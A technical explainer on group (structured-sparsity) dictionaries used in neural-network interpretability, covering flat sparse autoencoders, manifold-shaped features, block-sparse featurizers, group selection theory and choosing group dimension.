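# Scaling and optimization difficulties of structured-sparsity dictionaries

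## What structured-sparsity dictionaries are and how they are trained

A structured-sparsity dictionary is a learned set of vectors used to decompose a neural network's internal activations, in which the vectors switch on and off in small groups. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for this job, whose vectors switch on and off individually. Both are used in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces structured sparsity to statistics and signal processing, where researchers have studied sparsity over groups since the 2000s. Most of the published work applying it to large trained networks dates from 2026, and the dictionaries in that work are far smaller than the largest sparse autoencoders.

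### Activations, features and the flat sparse autoencoder

An activation is the vector of $d$ numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token of text or one patch of an image. For example, $d$ is 768 in the language model GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the larger Mistral-7B. A feature is a property of the input that the activation encodes, such as that the token names a weekday. Single coordinates of an activation seldom correspond to single features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents many more features than it has dimensions, using nearly orthogonal directions. The overlap between these directions causes little interference as long as only a few features are present on any one input.

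If that is right, an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and dictionary learning can try to recover the list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer, on the activations of a language model. We use "flat SAE" for the ordinary kind, whose units are single directions.

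A flat SAE has an encoder, a selection rule and a decoder. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with the activation $x$ written as a row vector and $c$ standing for a learned offset, they are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big((x - c)W\big), \qquad \hat{x} = zD + c.$$

The encoder matrix $W$ turns the activation into one score for each unit, or latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder $D$ holds one direction per latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of those $k$ latents, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $c$ to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

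Earlier SAEs used a rectifier (ReLU) instead of TopK, which sets negative scores to zero, and added to the loss a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ on the sum of the resulting scores. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty because it shrinks every active score toward zero and controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through a tuned coefficient. TopK fixes that number in advance. Both TopK and rules with a learned threshold remain in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, uses SAEs of both kinds, with hundreds of latents active out of 10,000 to 100,000.

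### Features that do not fit a single direction

A latent in a flat SAE can express only how strongly something is present, which suits features that vary only in strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that vary in other ways. They clustered the decoder directions of flat SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity and looked at what each cluster reconstructed on its own. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster's reconstructions, and the months did in another's.

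To distinguish such cases from pairs of ordinary features, they defined a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to two values. The circles also affect the models' answers. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer, and in early layers it did so almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer. However, the researchers found few other clusters with a shape they could interpret, and they left open whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

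A flat SAE that can turn on only one latent at a time needs many latents to reconstruct a circle accurately. If the circle has radius 1 and the latents point in $N$ evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point lies at an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest direction, which leaves an error of $\sin(\pi/N)$. An error below 0.1 then takes 32 latents, and an error below 0.01 takes 315. Two directions with signed coefficients would reconstruct every point exactly, but both would have to be on at once.

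Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature's values fill a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in an $m$-dimensional subspace, and at most $k < m$ latents can be active for it, the total number of latents needed for error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$. For a three-dimensional feature and one active latent, a tenfold reduction in error multiplies this lower bound by 100.

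Real flat SAEs keep dozens or hundreds of latents on at once, so nothing forces them to use only one for the weekday. In SAEs trained with the older $\ell_1$ penalty, fragmenting the circle can also lower the loss. A point at distance $t$ along the diagonal between two orthogonal latents needs a coefficient of $t/\sqrt{2}$ on each, for a total of about $1.41t$. An extra latent pointing along the diagonal reaches the same point with a coefficient of $t$. Dalili and Mahdavi show that, when the penalty is weak enough, adding any such redundant direction strictly lowers the average loss, even though the original two latents already span the plane. Their proof covers the $\ell_1$ penalty but not TopK, so whether the result holds for current SAEs has to be tested empirically.

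Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, went and measured it. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle or a helix. They distinguish three ways in which a flat SAE can represent one:

- In *capture*, one small fixed set of latents, no larger than the dimension of the subspace around the manifold, reconstructs every point on it.
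- In *shattering*, different stretches of the manifold use nearly disjoint sets of latents.
- In *dilution*, the sets for different stretches overlap a good deal, yet no small fixed set covers the whole.

They trained five types of flat SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they then added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step, and measured how much of the manifold the chosen latents reconstructed. Reconstruction levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, an effect called dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite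 ends of a single continuous shape. The reconstruction preserves this geometry, but a reader who inspects latents one by one will not see it.

### The additive model and the group code

Structured-sparsity dictionaries are based on a hypothesis that Bhalla and colleagues call the additive mixture of manifolds. Under this hypothesis, there are many manifolds, a few of them are present on any given input, and the activation is the sum of one point from each of those few. Superposition in the older sense is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

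Group dictionaries add one assumption, that each manifold sits inside a flat subspace of low dimension. This dimension can exceed the number of ways in which a point can move along the manifold. One angle fixes a point on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions; a helix, also a curve, takes up three. With a subspace of dimension $b$ for every feature, the model reads

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

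$S$ is the set of active groups. $D_g$ is a stack of $b$ directions that span the subspace of group $g$, and the code $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers that locates the activation inside that subspace. The code's length $\|z_g\|$, called the group norm, measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the feature's value. For a group that holds the weekday circle, a large norm means that the token is a weekday, and the angle identifies which one.

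The sparsity should then fall on groups and leave the coordinates inside an active group free. Fel and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. If each group is independently off with high probability, and otherwise takes any code within a ball with equal probability, the most probable code for a given activation minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active groups}).$$

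The objective has no term that penalizes individual coordinates. Finding its exact minimum is NP-hard in general because it requires searching over sets of groups. Every practical dictionary replaces this search with a rule that takes less computation.

The additive model is still a hypothesis about real networks, and both Bhalla et al. and Fel et al. present it as one. Bhalla et al. add that even the word "manifold" may turn out to be wrong for what these networks contain.

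### One forward pass

SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary, serves as the example. It has $G = 4{,}096$ groups of dimension $b = 6$, of which $k = 20$ may be active. An activation of 768 numbers passes through it as follows.

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and produces $G \times b = 24{,}576$ numbers, which fall into 4,096 provisional codes of six numbers each.
2. The dictionary computes the norm of every provisional code.
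3. The selection rule keeps the 20 groups with the largest norms, with all six of their coordinates, and sets the other 4,076 groups to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each surviving code by the six directions of its group and adds up the results.

This pass has no rectifier, so the codes can be negative. A rectifier would confine a two-dimensional code to one quadrant and reduce a circle around the origin to an arc. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that removing the rectifier mattered in all the variants they built. With $b = 1$, the group norm is the absolute value of one number, and the procedure becomes a flat TopK SAE with signed scores.

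Selecting groups by norm can give a different result from selecting them by largest coordinate. Suppose two groups of dimension 2 have provisional codes $(3, 4)$ and $(4.5, 0)$, and only one can be active. The norms are $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and $4.5$, so selection by norm keeps the first group. Selection by largest coordinate keeps the second, because 4.5 is greater than 4. If all four directions are orthogonal and the activation is exactly the sum of the two contributions, selection by norm is also more accurate, because dropping the second group gives a squared error of $4.5^2 = 20.25$, while dropping the first gives 25.

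A flat SAE with the same four directions and the same budget of two active coordinates would have an even lower squared error of 9, because it would keep the 4 and the 4.5 and lose only the 3. But it would report the first feature at $(0, 4)$ instead of $(3, 4)$, which is the wrong place on the manifold. A group dictionary thus reconstructs the activation less accurately in exchange for keeping each feature's coordinates together. Dalili and Mahdavi found the same trade-off at full scale on GPT-2, where they compared dictionaries that all had 24,576 directions and aimed at 120 active coordinates. They fed each reconstruction back into the network and scored how well it still predicted the next token, with 100% for the original activation and 0% for a vector of zeros. SASA reached 98.7%, and two flat SAEs reached 99.6% and 99.7%. They also picked the units that best detect a family of concepts,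 such as weekdays, and trained a linear classifier to tell from those units which member was present. The classifier reached 86.2% accuracy with one SASA group and 68.9% with up to six latents of the best flat SAE.

### One training step

Training repeats the forward pass on batches of activations and slightly adjusts the encoder and decoder each time. A step of SASA begins by rescaling every decoder direction to length 1. Without such a limit, halving the length of a group's directions and doubling its code would leave the reconstruction unchanged, so group norms would not be comparable between groups. A batch of 4,096 tokens then goes through the forward pass. The loss is the average squared error plus a term to revive unused parts of the dictionary and a term to keep each group's rank low. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, then updates the weights.

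The gradient shows what a group can learn from one input. Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, and $W_g$ for the part of the encoder that produces the code of group $g$. For an active group, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_g} = -2\, z_g^{\top} r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_g} = -2\, x^{\top} r D_g^{\top}.$$

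The decoder gradient moves the group's directions toward whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to the code. The encoder gradient changes the code that the encoder will produce for similar activations. Both gradients are zero for an inactive group. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same of TopK in flat SAEs. The selection step has no useful gradient either, because slightly increasing the norm of an unselected group normally doesn't change which group is selected. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't train a group on inputs for which it wasn't selected, even where it would have done better than the group that was.

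In the small example, the first group is selected with the code $(3, 4)$, so the reconstruction is missing the second group's contribution. The update adds this missing part to the first group's two directions, in the ratio 3 to 4, and leaves the second group unchanged. Over many inputs, these updates cancel if the codes of the two features vary independently around zero. If the codes vary together, the updates add up and the first group begins to absorb the second feature.

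Group dictionaries borrow an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues that gives unselected units some gradient by training them to reconstruct the missing part $r$. SASA applies this loss to individual coordinates that have been inactive for the last 100 steps (1,000 on Mistral-7B). Fel and colleagues apply it to whole groups, using those that ranked next by norm after the selected ones.

Tests on artificial data suggest that the procedure works when the additive model is true. Fel and colleagues embedded 128 known features, half of them line segments and half curved manifolds, in a 128-dimensional space and summed four at a time. The best single group for each feature explained on average 93% to 97% of that feature's variance, depending on the variant, out of a possible 99%. A flat SAE explained about 53%, even when the number of best-fitting latents used for each feature equaled the feature's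 dimension.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on data of the same design. Groups scored 77%, and a flat SAE with the same number of parameters scored 36%. Regrouping the flat SAE's latents after training raised its score to as much as 65%. Groups may have scored lower than in Fel and colleagues' test partly because of tuning, since Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting and Jerpelea and Ananthram used a single setting. Both tests used data constructed to fit the model, but real activations may not fit it.

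Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere and with one active group, SASA's loss is lowest when one group represents the whole feature, provided that the group is large enough and the rank penalty weak enough. They leave open whether the learned encoder selects the right groups when several features are present at once, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

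### Three families, and what a trainer has to set

Three families of methods use multi-dimensional units. *Group dictionaries* reconstruct an activation as a sum of contributions from a few linear subspaces. They include SASA and the block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) that Goodfire published in June 2026. The BSFs have three variants, Vanilla, Grassmannian and Group Lasso, which differ in their constraints and in how they select groups. *Mixtures of local subspaces*, such as the mixture of factor analyzers in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) by Shafran and colleagues, cover activation space with many low-dimensional Gaussian regions and identify which region an activation came from. *Small nonlinear autoencoders*, such as Francel's SMixAE (2026), give each unit its own autoencoder with a narrow middle layer.

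Training a group dictionary requires choosing the group dimension $b$, the number of groups $G$, the number of active groups $k$, the initial weights, and the amount of data. The symbols for the first three vary between papers, and even within *Structuring Sparsity*. Its main text uses $k$ for the number of active groups, but its appendices on training use $k$ for the group dimension and $\ell$ for the number of active groups.

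| Quantity | Symbol here | Dalili and Mahdavi | Fel and colleagues, main text | Fel and colleagues, training appendices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group dimension | $b$ | $r$ | $b$ | $k$ |
| Number of groups | $G$ | $K$ | $G$ | $G$ |
| Active groups | $k$ | $s$ | $k$ | $\ell$ |

Two products matter when comparing dictionaries. $G \times b$ is the number of decoder directions, which sets the dictionary's size in memory, and $k \times b$ is the number of active coordinates. Even when both match, a group dictionary has much less freedom than a flat one in which coordinates can be active together. With $b = 6$, for example, choosing 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 179 bits, while choosing 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,089. For Mistral-7B, SASA has 4,096 groups of dimension 8 with 10 active. Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on the vision model DINOv3 with $b$ from 1 to 32, $G$ from 4,096 to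 32,768 and $k$ from 8 to 64, leaving out the largest combinations.

Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder of their flat SAE to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts by reading the same direction that it writes. The Vanilla BSF does the same with groups and also scales the encoder so that the initial group norms have a sensible size. According to Fel and colleagues, this initialization prevents most dead groups (groups that are never selected), even without the auxiliary loss.

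The amount of data determines how often each group is trained. SASA used 300 million training tokens for GPT-2, or about 73,000 steps, and 500 million for Mistral-7B. With 20 active groups per token, a GPT-2 batch of 4,096 tokens makes 81,920 selections, an average of 20 per group. A group for a rare feature is selected far less often and may go many batches without being selected.

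## Selecting which groups are active

Once the active groups are chosen, finding their best codes is an ordinary least-squares problem with $k \times b$ unknowns. Choosing the groups is harder. SASA's GPT-2 dictionary has about $2^{179}$ candidate sets of groups for each token, and finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can always find it unless P equals NP.

Selecting the active groups is difficult because groups overlap, so how much one group reduces the squared error depends on which others are active. If all groups were orthogonal, each group's reduction would be independent of the others, and keeping the $k$ groups with the largest norms would be optimal. But 768 dimensions can hold only 128 mutually orthogonal groups of dimension 6, and SASA has 32 times as many.

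Suppose groups A and B are orthogonal. Each direction of a third group, C, has a cosine of 0.5 with the matching direction of A and is orthogonal to all other directions in A and B. An activation contains a contribution of length 10 from A and one of length 3 from B. Projecting the activation onto each group gives lengths of 10 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, although C is absent. An encoder that keeps the two groups with the largest projections therefore selects A and C, and the sum of those projections reconstructs the activation with a squared error of 34. Selecting A and B would give an error of zero.

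### Three approximations and three encoders

Fel and colleagues name three ways around the search, which are to select groups greedily, to project, or to relax the penalty.

Greedy selection adds one group at a time. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) describes the standard version, block orthogonal matching pursuit (block OMP). It picks the group that best matches the activation, fits the codes of all groups picked so far by least squares, subtracts the result, and repeats on the remainder. In the example it picks A first, and subtracting A's contribution lowers C's score to zero, so it picks B next. Block OMP never drops a group it has picked, so it can't undo an early mistake. It also needs $k$ passes over the dictionary for every activation, while an SAE needs one.

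Projection computes all the codes in a single pass and keeps the $k$ largest, so the other groups cannot be rescored once the strongest is known. Relaxation replaces the number of active groups with the sum of the group norms, $\|z\|_{2,1} = \sum_g \|z_g\|$, which makes the problem convex. However, it no longer controls the number of active groups exactly, and it distorts their codes, as shown below.

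The three BSFs use projection or relaxation. With $\Pi_k$ for the rule that keeps the $k$ groups of largest norm, and $a$ for a learned offset, their codes are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Vanilla:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(xW + a)\\
\text{Grassmannian:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(\gamma\, xD^{\top}), \quad D_g D_g^{\top} = I \text{ for every } g\\
\text{Group Lasso:}\quad & z = \mathrm{sh}_\theta(xW + a), \quad \text{with } \lambda\|z\|_{2,1} \text{ added to the loss.}
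\end{aligned}
$$

The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder $W$ separately from its decoder. The Grassmannian BSF keeps the directions within each group orthonormal and encodes an activation by projecting it onto them, without a separate encoder. A single learned number $\gamma$ rescales all codes equally, which improves the reconstruction without affecting which groups are selected. The Group Lasso BSF learns a separate encoder, like the Vanilla BSF, but selects groups with a soft threshold, $\mathrm{sh}_\theta$.

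All three resemble the first step of a longer algorithm. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the flat SAE encoder by running a standard iterative solver for one step from a code of zero. That step scores the activation against every direction, then applies a rule that enforces sparsity, such as ReLU or TopK. Each rule corresponds to a different penalty. The encoder omits the further steps that would correct the scores for overlap between directions.

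A free encoder can remove some of this interference. In the example, it can learn to score C using only the part of C's directions that lies outside A, so C scores zero when only A and B are present. The Grassmannian BSF can't do this without also changing the decoder. But no linear encoder can remove all such interference from a large dictionary, because a linear map from 768 numbers cannot produce 24,576 independent scores.

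### Shrinkage under the group penalty

The soft threshold acts on a provisional code $u$ of one group as follows:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(u) = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|u\|},\, 0\right) u.$$

A group whose norm is below $\theta$ is set to zero, and every other group has its norm reduced by $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the code $(3, 4)$ becomes $(2.4, 3.2)$, and its norm falls from 5 to 4. The direction stays the same, so a weekday keeps its place on the circle, but the reconstruction understates how strongly the weekday is present. Weaker groups shrink by a larger fraction, since a norm of 1.5 falls to 0.5.

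The relaxed penalty causes this shortening because it increases with the length of a code. Each slight shortening lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error, until the code is $\theta$ too short. A penalty on the number of active groups does not depend on the length of their codes, so shortening them would not reduce it. The hard rule $\Pi_k$ likewise leaves $(3, 4)$ unchanged.

The Group Lasso BSF learns a separate threshold for each group, and the number of active groups varies from one activation to the next. Fel and colleagues set a target for the average number of active groups and apply the $\ell_{2,1}$ penalty only while the number exceeds that target. Below it, the remaining losses can reactivate groups. They found that this schedule controlled sparsity better than tuning $\lambda$ alone, but they regard it as a practical device and leave a more principled one to future work.

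### Why the codes need signs

Like SASA, every BSF allows negative codes. A rectifier would confine each group to a cone, the set of non-negative combinations of the group's directions. For a two-dimensional code, this cone is a quadrant. For $b$ orthogonal directions, it covers $1/2^b$ of the subspace, or 1/64 when $b = 6$. The additive model does not confine features to such a region. A rectified group can cover its whole subspace by pairing every direction with its opposite, but that takes $2b$ directions instead of $b$. Otherwise, several groups have to share the feature, each covering one cone.

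For flat SAEs the evidence on signed codes is mixed. Zhu and colleagues kept the $k$ scores of largest absolute value and reported better reconstruction than TopK on four language models. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same on artificial data, where the squared error fell from 0.447 to 0.318. But on real activations signed codes did slightly worse, with an error of 0.177 against 0.166 on the language model Pythia-160M and 0.235 against 0.217 on the vision model DINOv2. We can infer little about groups from these results, because rectifying a flat latent loses only one direction, which a second latent can supply, while rectifying a group of dimension 6 loses almost all of its subspace.

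### When greedy selection provably works

Under some conditions block OMP is certain to find the right groups. Let $\mu$ be the block coherence, the largest cosine between any direction in one group's subspace and any direction in another's. Suppose that the dictionary is known, that the directions within each group are orthonormal, and that the activation is exactly a sum of contributions from $k$ groups. Then block OMP recovers all $k$ groups and their codes if

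$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Dalili and Mahdavi state the condition in this form. Eldar and colleagues, who proved it, divide the coherence by the group dimension and get an equivalent inequality. They show that the same condition suffices for finding, among the codes that reproduce the activation exactly, the one with the smallest sum of group norms.

Let the strongest active group contribute a vector of length $M$. The other $k-1$ active groups can lower its score by at most $(k-1)\mu M$, while an inactive group can score at most $k\mu M$. An active group therefore has the highest score whenever $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The remainder after subtraction is still a sum of contributions from active groups, so the same argument applies to the next round.

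A one-pass rule needs a stronger condition, because the weakest active group, of norm $m$, must outscore every inactive group while the strong groups are still present. The same argument guarantees this only if $m/M > (2k-1)\mu$, which is a worst-case condition. *Group Model Selection Using Marginal Correlations* (Bajwa and Mixon, 2012) analyzes one-pass selection by group norm for randomly chosen active sets, again with a known dictionary and no noise. When the groups overlap little enough, the rule finds, for nearly all active sets, every group whose norm exceeds a threshold proportional to $\mu\sqrt{\log G}$ times the norm of the whole code. It may miss groups below the threshold because of interference from stronger ones.

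The condition for block OMP is also very strict at realistic sizes. Averaging the overlap over all pairs of orthonormal groups shows that

$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{Gb - d}{d\,(G-1)},$$

however well the groups are arranged. At the size of SASA's GPT-2 dictionary, $\mu$ is at least 0.087, so the guarantee covers at most six active groups, and SASA uses 20. At the size of its Mistral-7B dictionary, the limit is 12 and SASA uses 10, which would still require groups spread almost as evenly as possible. Failing the condition does not mean that selection fails. In the example with A, B and C, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the guarantee covers only one active group, yet block OMP finds both.

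### From a known dictionary to a learned encoder

Even where the inequality holds, it does not show whether SASA selects the right groups, because the theorem applies to an algorithm that already has the correct dictionary and goes over each activation repeatedly. SASA makes only one pass, and its encoder and dictionary are both still changing during training. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore leave the question open.

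For flat SAEs, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity must fall short of the best sparse code, even in settings where that code is recoverable. This shortfall, called the amortization gap, arises from replacing a separate search for each input with one fixed function. The proof relies on the limit mentioned earlier, that the rank of linear scores cannot exceed the dimension of the activation.

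Nelson and colleagues measured the gap by training several signed flat SAEs on the same artificial data, built from 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and comparing which latents two runs activated on the same input. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents active in either run) was 0.49 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.91 when ordinary OMP chose the latents from the same learned dictionaries. The dictionaries were therefore good, but the encoders did not make full use of them. An encoder that repeated its selection five times, each time correcting for the previous code, raised the overlap to 0.997.

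On Pythia-160M, the repeated encoder reduced the squared error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimization problem, because the encoder is evidently expressive enough to reconstruct well. So a model with a more powerful selection rule may fit real activations better and still learn different features in different runs.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the dictionary itself. On artificial data with enough measurements for exact recovery, an iterative solver that learned its own dictionary matched the true codes almost perfectly, while SAEs stayed at 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giving the solver a trained SAE's dictionary did not close the gap. Nelson and colleagues found a similar pattern in their rectified TopK SAEs, where OMP raised overlap only from 0.11 to 0.17.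 Replacing the encoder after training thus helps only if training has already found good directions, which in Nelson and colleagues' experiments depended on using signed codes. A group dictionary faces the same risk, because a group learns only from the inputs for which the encoder selects it.

### A failed attempt and a successful one

*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an earlier attempt by one of the researchers behind the weekday circles, working with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann. They divided the latents of a rectified SAE into equal-sized groups and penalized the sum of the group norms, $\|z\|_{2,1}$, which they called the $\ell_1/\ell_2$ penalty.

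The artificial data contained 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, each lying in a plane spanned by two random directions. Each circle was present with probability 1/100, so an input summed points from 16 circles on average. Flat SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents found the planes but recovered only about half of the variance, and the larger one used about twice as many latents for each plane. Groups of two latents were meant to prevent this splitting.

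The two latents in each group did end up in the plane of a single circle, but they pointed in the same direction. The penalty is lower for such duplicates. A contribution of length $t$ has a group norm of $t$ if one latent produces it, but only about $0.71t$ if two identical latents each have a coefficient of $t/2$. An extra loss on similar directions within a group made the two latents perpendicular. Several groups still shared each plane, and the researchers never solved that problem.

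They also trained group SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. At equal sparsity, these explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE and preserved next-token predictions slightly better. Latents in the same group often fired on the same tokens, but the planes they spanned showed little striking structure. For months of the year, the researchers examined what the 25 most active latents reconstructed. Both the group SAE and the flat one produced a circle, and each needed many latents to span it. The group latents tended to fire on several neighboring months, while the flat ones fired mostly on single months. Group SAEs with gating or TopK lost the advantage in explained variance, and TopK did especially badly, though the researchers did not explore either version far.

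They also could not get an SAE to learn its own groups. When they shuffled the latents of a trained group SAE between groups and resumed training on artificial data, the original groupings did not re-form. In a separate toy problem, they gave each item a position in a plane and trained items that occurred together to move closer. This worked when only one group occurred at a time, but training also pulled together independent groups that sometimes coincided, which distorted the layout. They stopped after about three months, and the post advises against pursuing this direction without a specific new idea.

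The BSF toy experiment had the opposite result, with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.93 to 0.97 for single groups against 0.53 for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues used 300,000 noiseless training inputs and gave every feature the same average size to keep large shapes from dominating the loss. They matched each feature to the group whose activity best predicted its presence. They computed the score only on inputs that contain the feature, so it does not count cases where a group activates when the feature is absent. An oracle that knew the true active subspaces and fitted the codes by least squares set the ceiling of 0.99.

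These data do not meet the coherence condition either, so one-pass selection succeeded without the guarantee. With four active groups, the condition requires $\mu$ below 1/7, and about one in ten pairs of random directions in 128 dimensions has a larger cosine than that.

Several differences could explain the contrast, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The rectifier is a strong candidate. A rectified group with two perpendicular latents covers a quarter of its plane, so covering a full circle with only one group active at each point takes four groups. With fewer groups, some points would need two active at once, which the penalty discourages. The cone argument therefore predicts the unsolved problem of several groups per plane. The penalty alone is a weaker explanation, because the Group Lasso BSF uses the same penalty with signed codes and scored about as well as the other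 BSFs.

The data in the LessWrong experiment was also harder than the BSF data. An average input contained 16 circles, each contributing a vector of length about 1, and their sum projects onto the plane of an absent circle with a typical length of $\sqrt{16 \times 2/200} = 0.4$. By chance, about three of the nearly 1,600 absent circles would have a projection longer than 1. Even an encoder that knew every plane and kept the 16 largest projections would get roughly six of them wrong. In the BSF data, this typical length is $\sqrt{4 \times 2/128} = 0.25$ and only 124 features are absent, so an absent circle would almost never have a larger projection than a typical circle that is present.

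On GPT-2, the results disagree partly because the group dimensions and measures differed. SASA used signed codes and TopK selection over groups of six on the same layer, while the LessWrong experiments on weekdays and months used groups of two. In those experiments, the month circle appeared only in the third and fourth principal components, so the months varied along at least four dimensions, more than one group of two could hold. SASA's advantage was in predicting family members, not in reconstruction, where the LessWrong group SAEs had their small lead.

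## Choosing the dimension of the groups

A group that is too small for a feature leaves the rest of that feature to other groups, while a group that is too large can hold several features. Groups of two, for example, were too small for the months on GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi tested small groups on artificial activations, each the sum of four out of 256 features, with four groups active. Groups of dimension 16 explained 96% of the variance inside the subspaces of 16-dimensional features. Groups of dimension 8 explained 83%, and each 16-dimensional feature occupied about two groups.

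For a real network, nobody knows the right dimensions in advance, and published choices vary widely. Fel and colleagues used $b = 3$ for most of their work on DINOv3 but 16 for an image classifier and an image generator. SASA used 6 and 8. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used 12 for BSFs trained on DINOv3 with the help of object labels.

### Reconstruction error favors the extremes

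In the DINOv3 sweep, Fel and colleagues trained 288 BSFs, 96 of each variant, to see how $b$, $G$ and $k$ affect the result. They left out dictionaries with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates, so $b = 32$ occurs only with the smallest $G$ and $k$, and the largest $b$ at $G = 32{,}768$ is 4.

The share of variance explained on held-out activations rose with $b$, with $G$ and with $k$ in all three variants. It rose with $b$ because a Vanilla BSF with $b = 4$ can reproduce any Vanilla BSF with $b = 3$ by leaving the fourth direction of each group unused, so the lowest achievable error cannot go up. At $b = d$, a single group could reconstruct every activation perfectly without separating any features. When Chang and Krutsylo widened their groups from 8 to 12 directions, explained variance also rose, by 1.60 percentage points, but the wider groups required 50% more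 parameters and active coordinates.

These comparisons hold $k$ fixed, so a larger $b$ also means more active coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi instead held the number of active coordinates at 120 and the number of directions at 12,288. Raising $b$ from 2 to 8 lowered the next-token score from 99.0% to 98.4%, and a flat TopK SAE of the same size scored 99.5%. Choosing $b$ by reconstruction therefore gives the largest $b$ when $k$ is fixed and $b = 1$ when $k \times b$ is fixed, and neither choice reflects the dimension of the features.

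### Description length

Fel and colleagues looked for a criterion that charges for extra dimensions as well as rewarding them. They treated each dictionary as a compression scheme and estimated how many bits it needs to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \tfrac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

The first term, the support term, is the description length of the set of active groups. The other terms are the description lengths of the coordinates inside those groups, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, and the dictionary, whose length is divided among the $N$ activations it describes.

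The accuracy matters because perfect transmission would take infinitely many bits. To find a reasonable level, the researchers coarsened DINOv3's activations step by step and tested how well simple linear models could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until $R^2$ fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main results use $R^2 = 0.8$, which allows an error $\delta$ of 20% of the variance.

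At this accuracy, encoding a direction in which the code has variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits if $\sigma^2$ exceeds the allowed error $\delta$, and almost none if $\sigma^2$ is well below it. A direction whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes 2 bits. The same formula gives the number of bits for the residual. Adding a dimension to every group increases the bits needed for the code and reduces those needed for the residual, and the best $b$ is where the two changes balance.

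The support term is the count that came to 179 bits for SASA's groups on GPT-2 and 1,089 for flat latents. With $G = 32{,}768$, $b = 3$ and $k = 16$, it is

$$\log_2\binom{32{,}768}{16} \approx 196 \text{ bits}.$$

For a flat code with 48 of 98,304 latents active, it is about 593 bits, or 397 more.

Each curve in the sweep varies $b$ at fixed $G$ and $k$, so the support term stays constant along the curve (approximately, in the Group Lasso BSF). The other three terms, rather than this saving, therefore determine the best $b$. Because $G$ and $k$ are fixed, the flat dictionary at the start of each curve also has fewer directions and fewer active coordinates than the group dictionaries on the rest of it.

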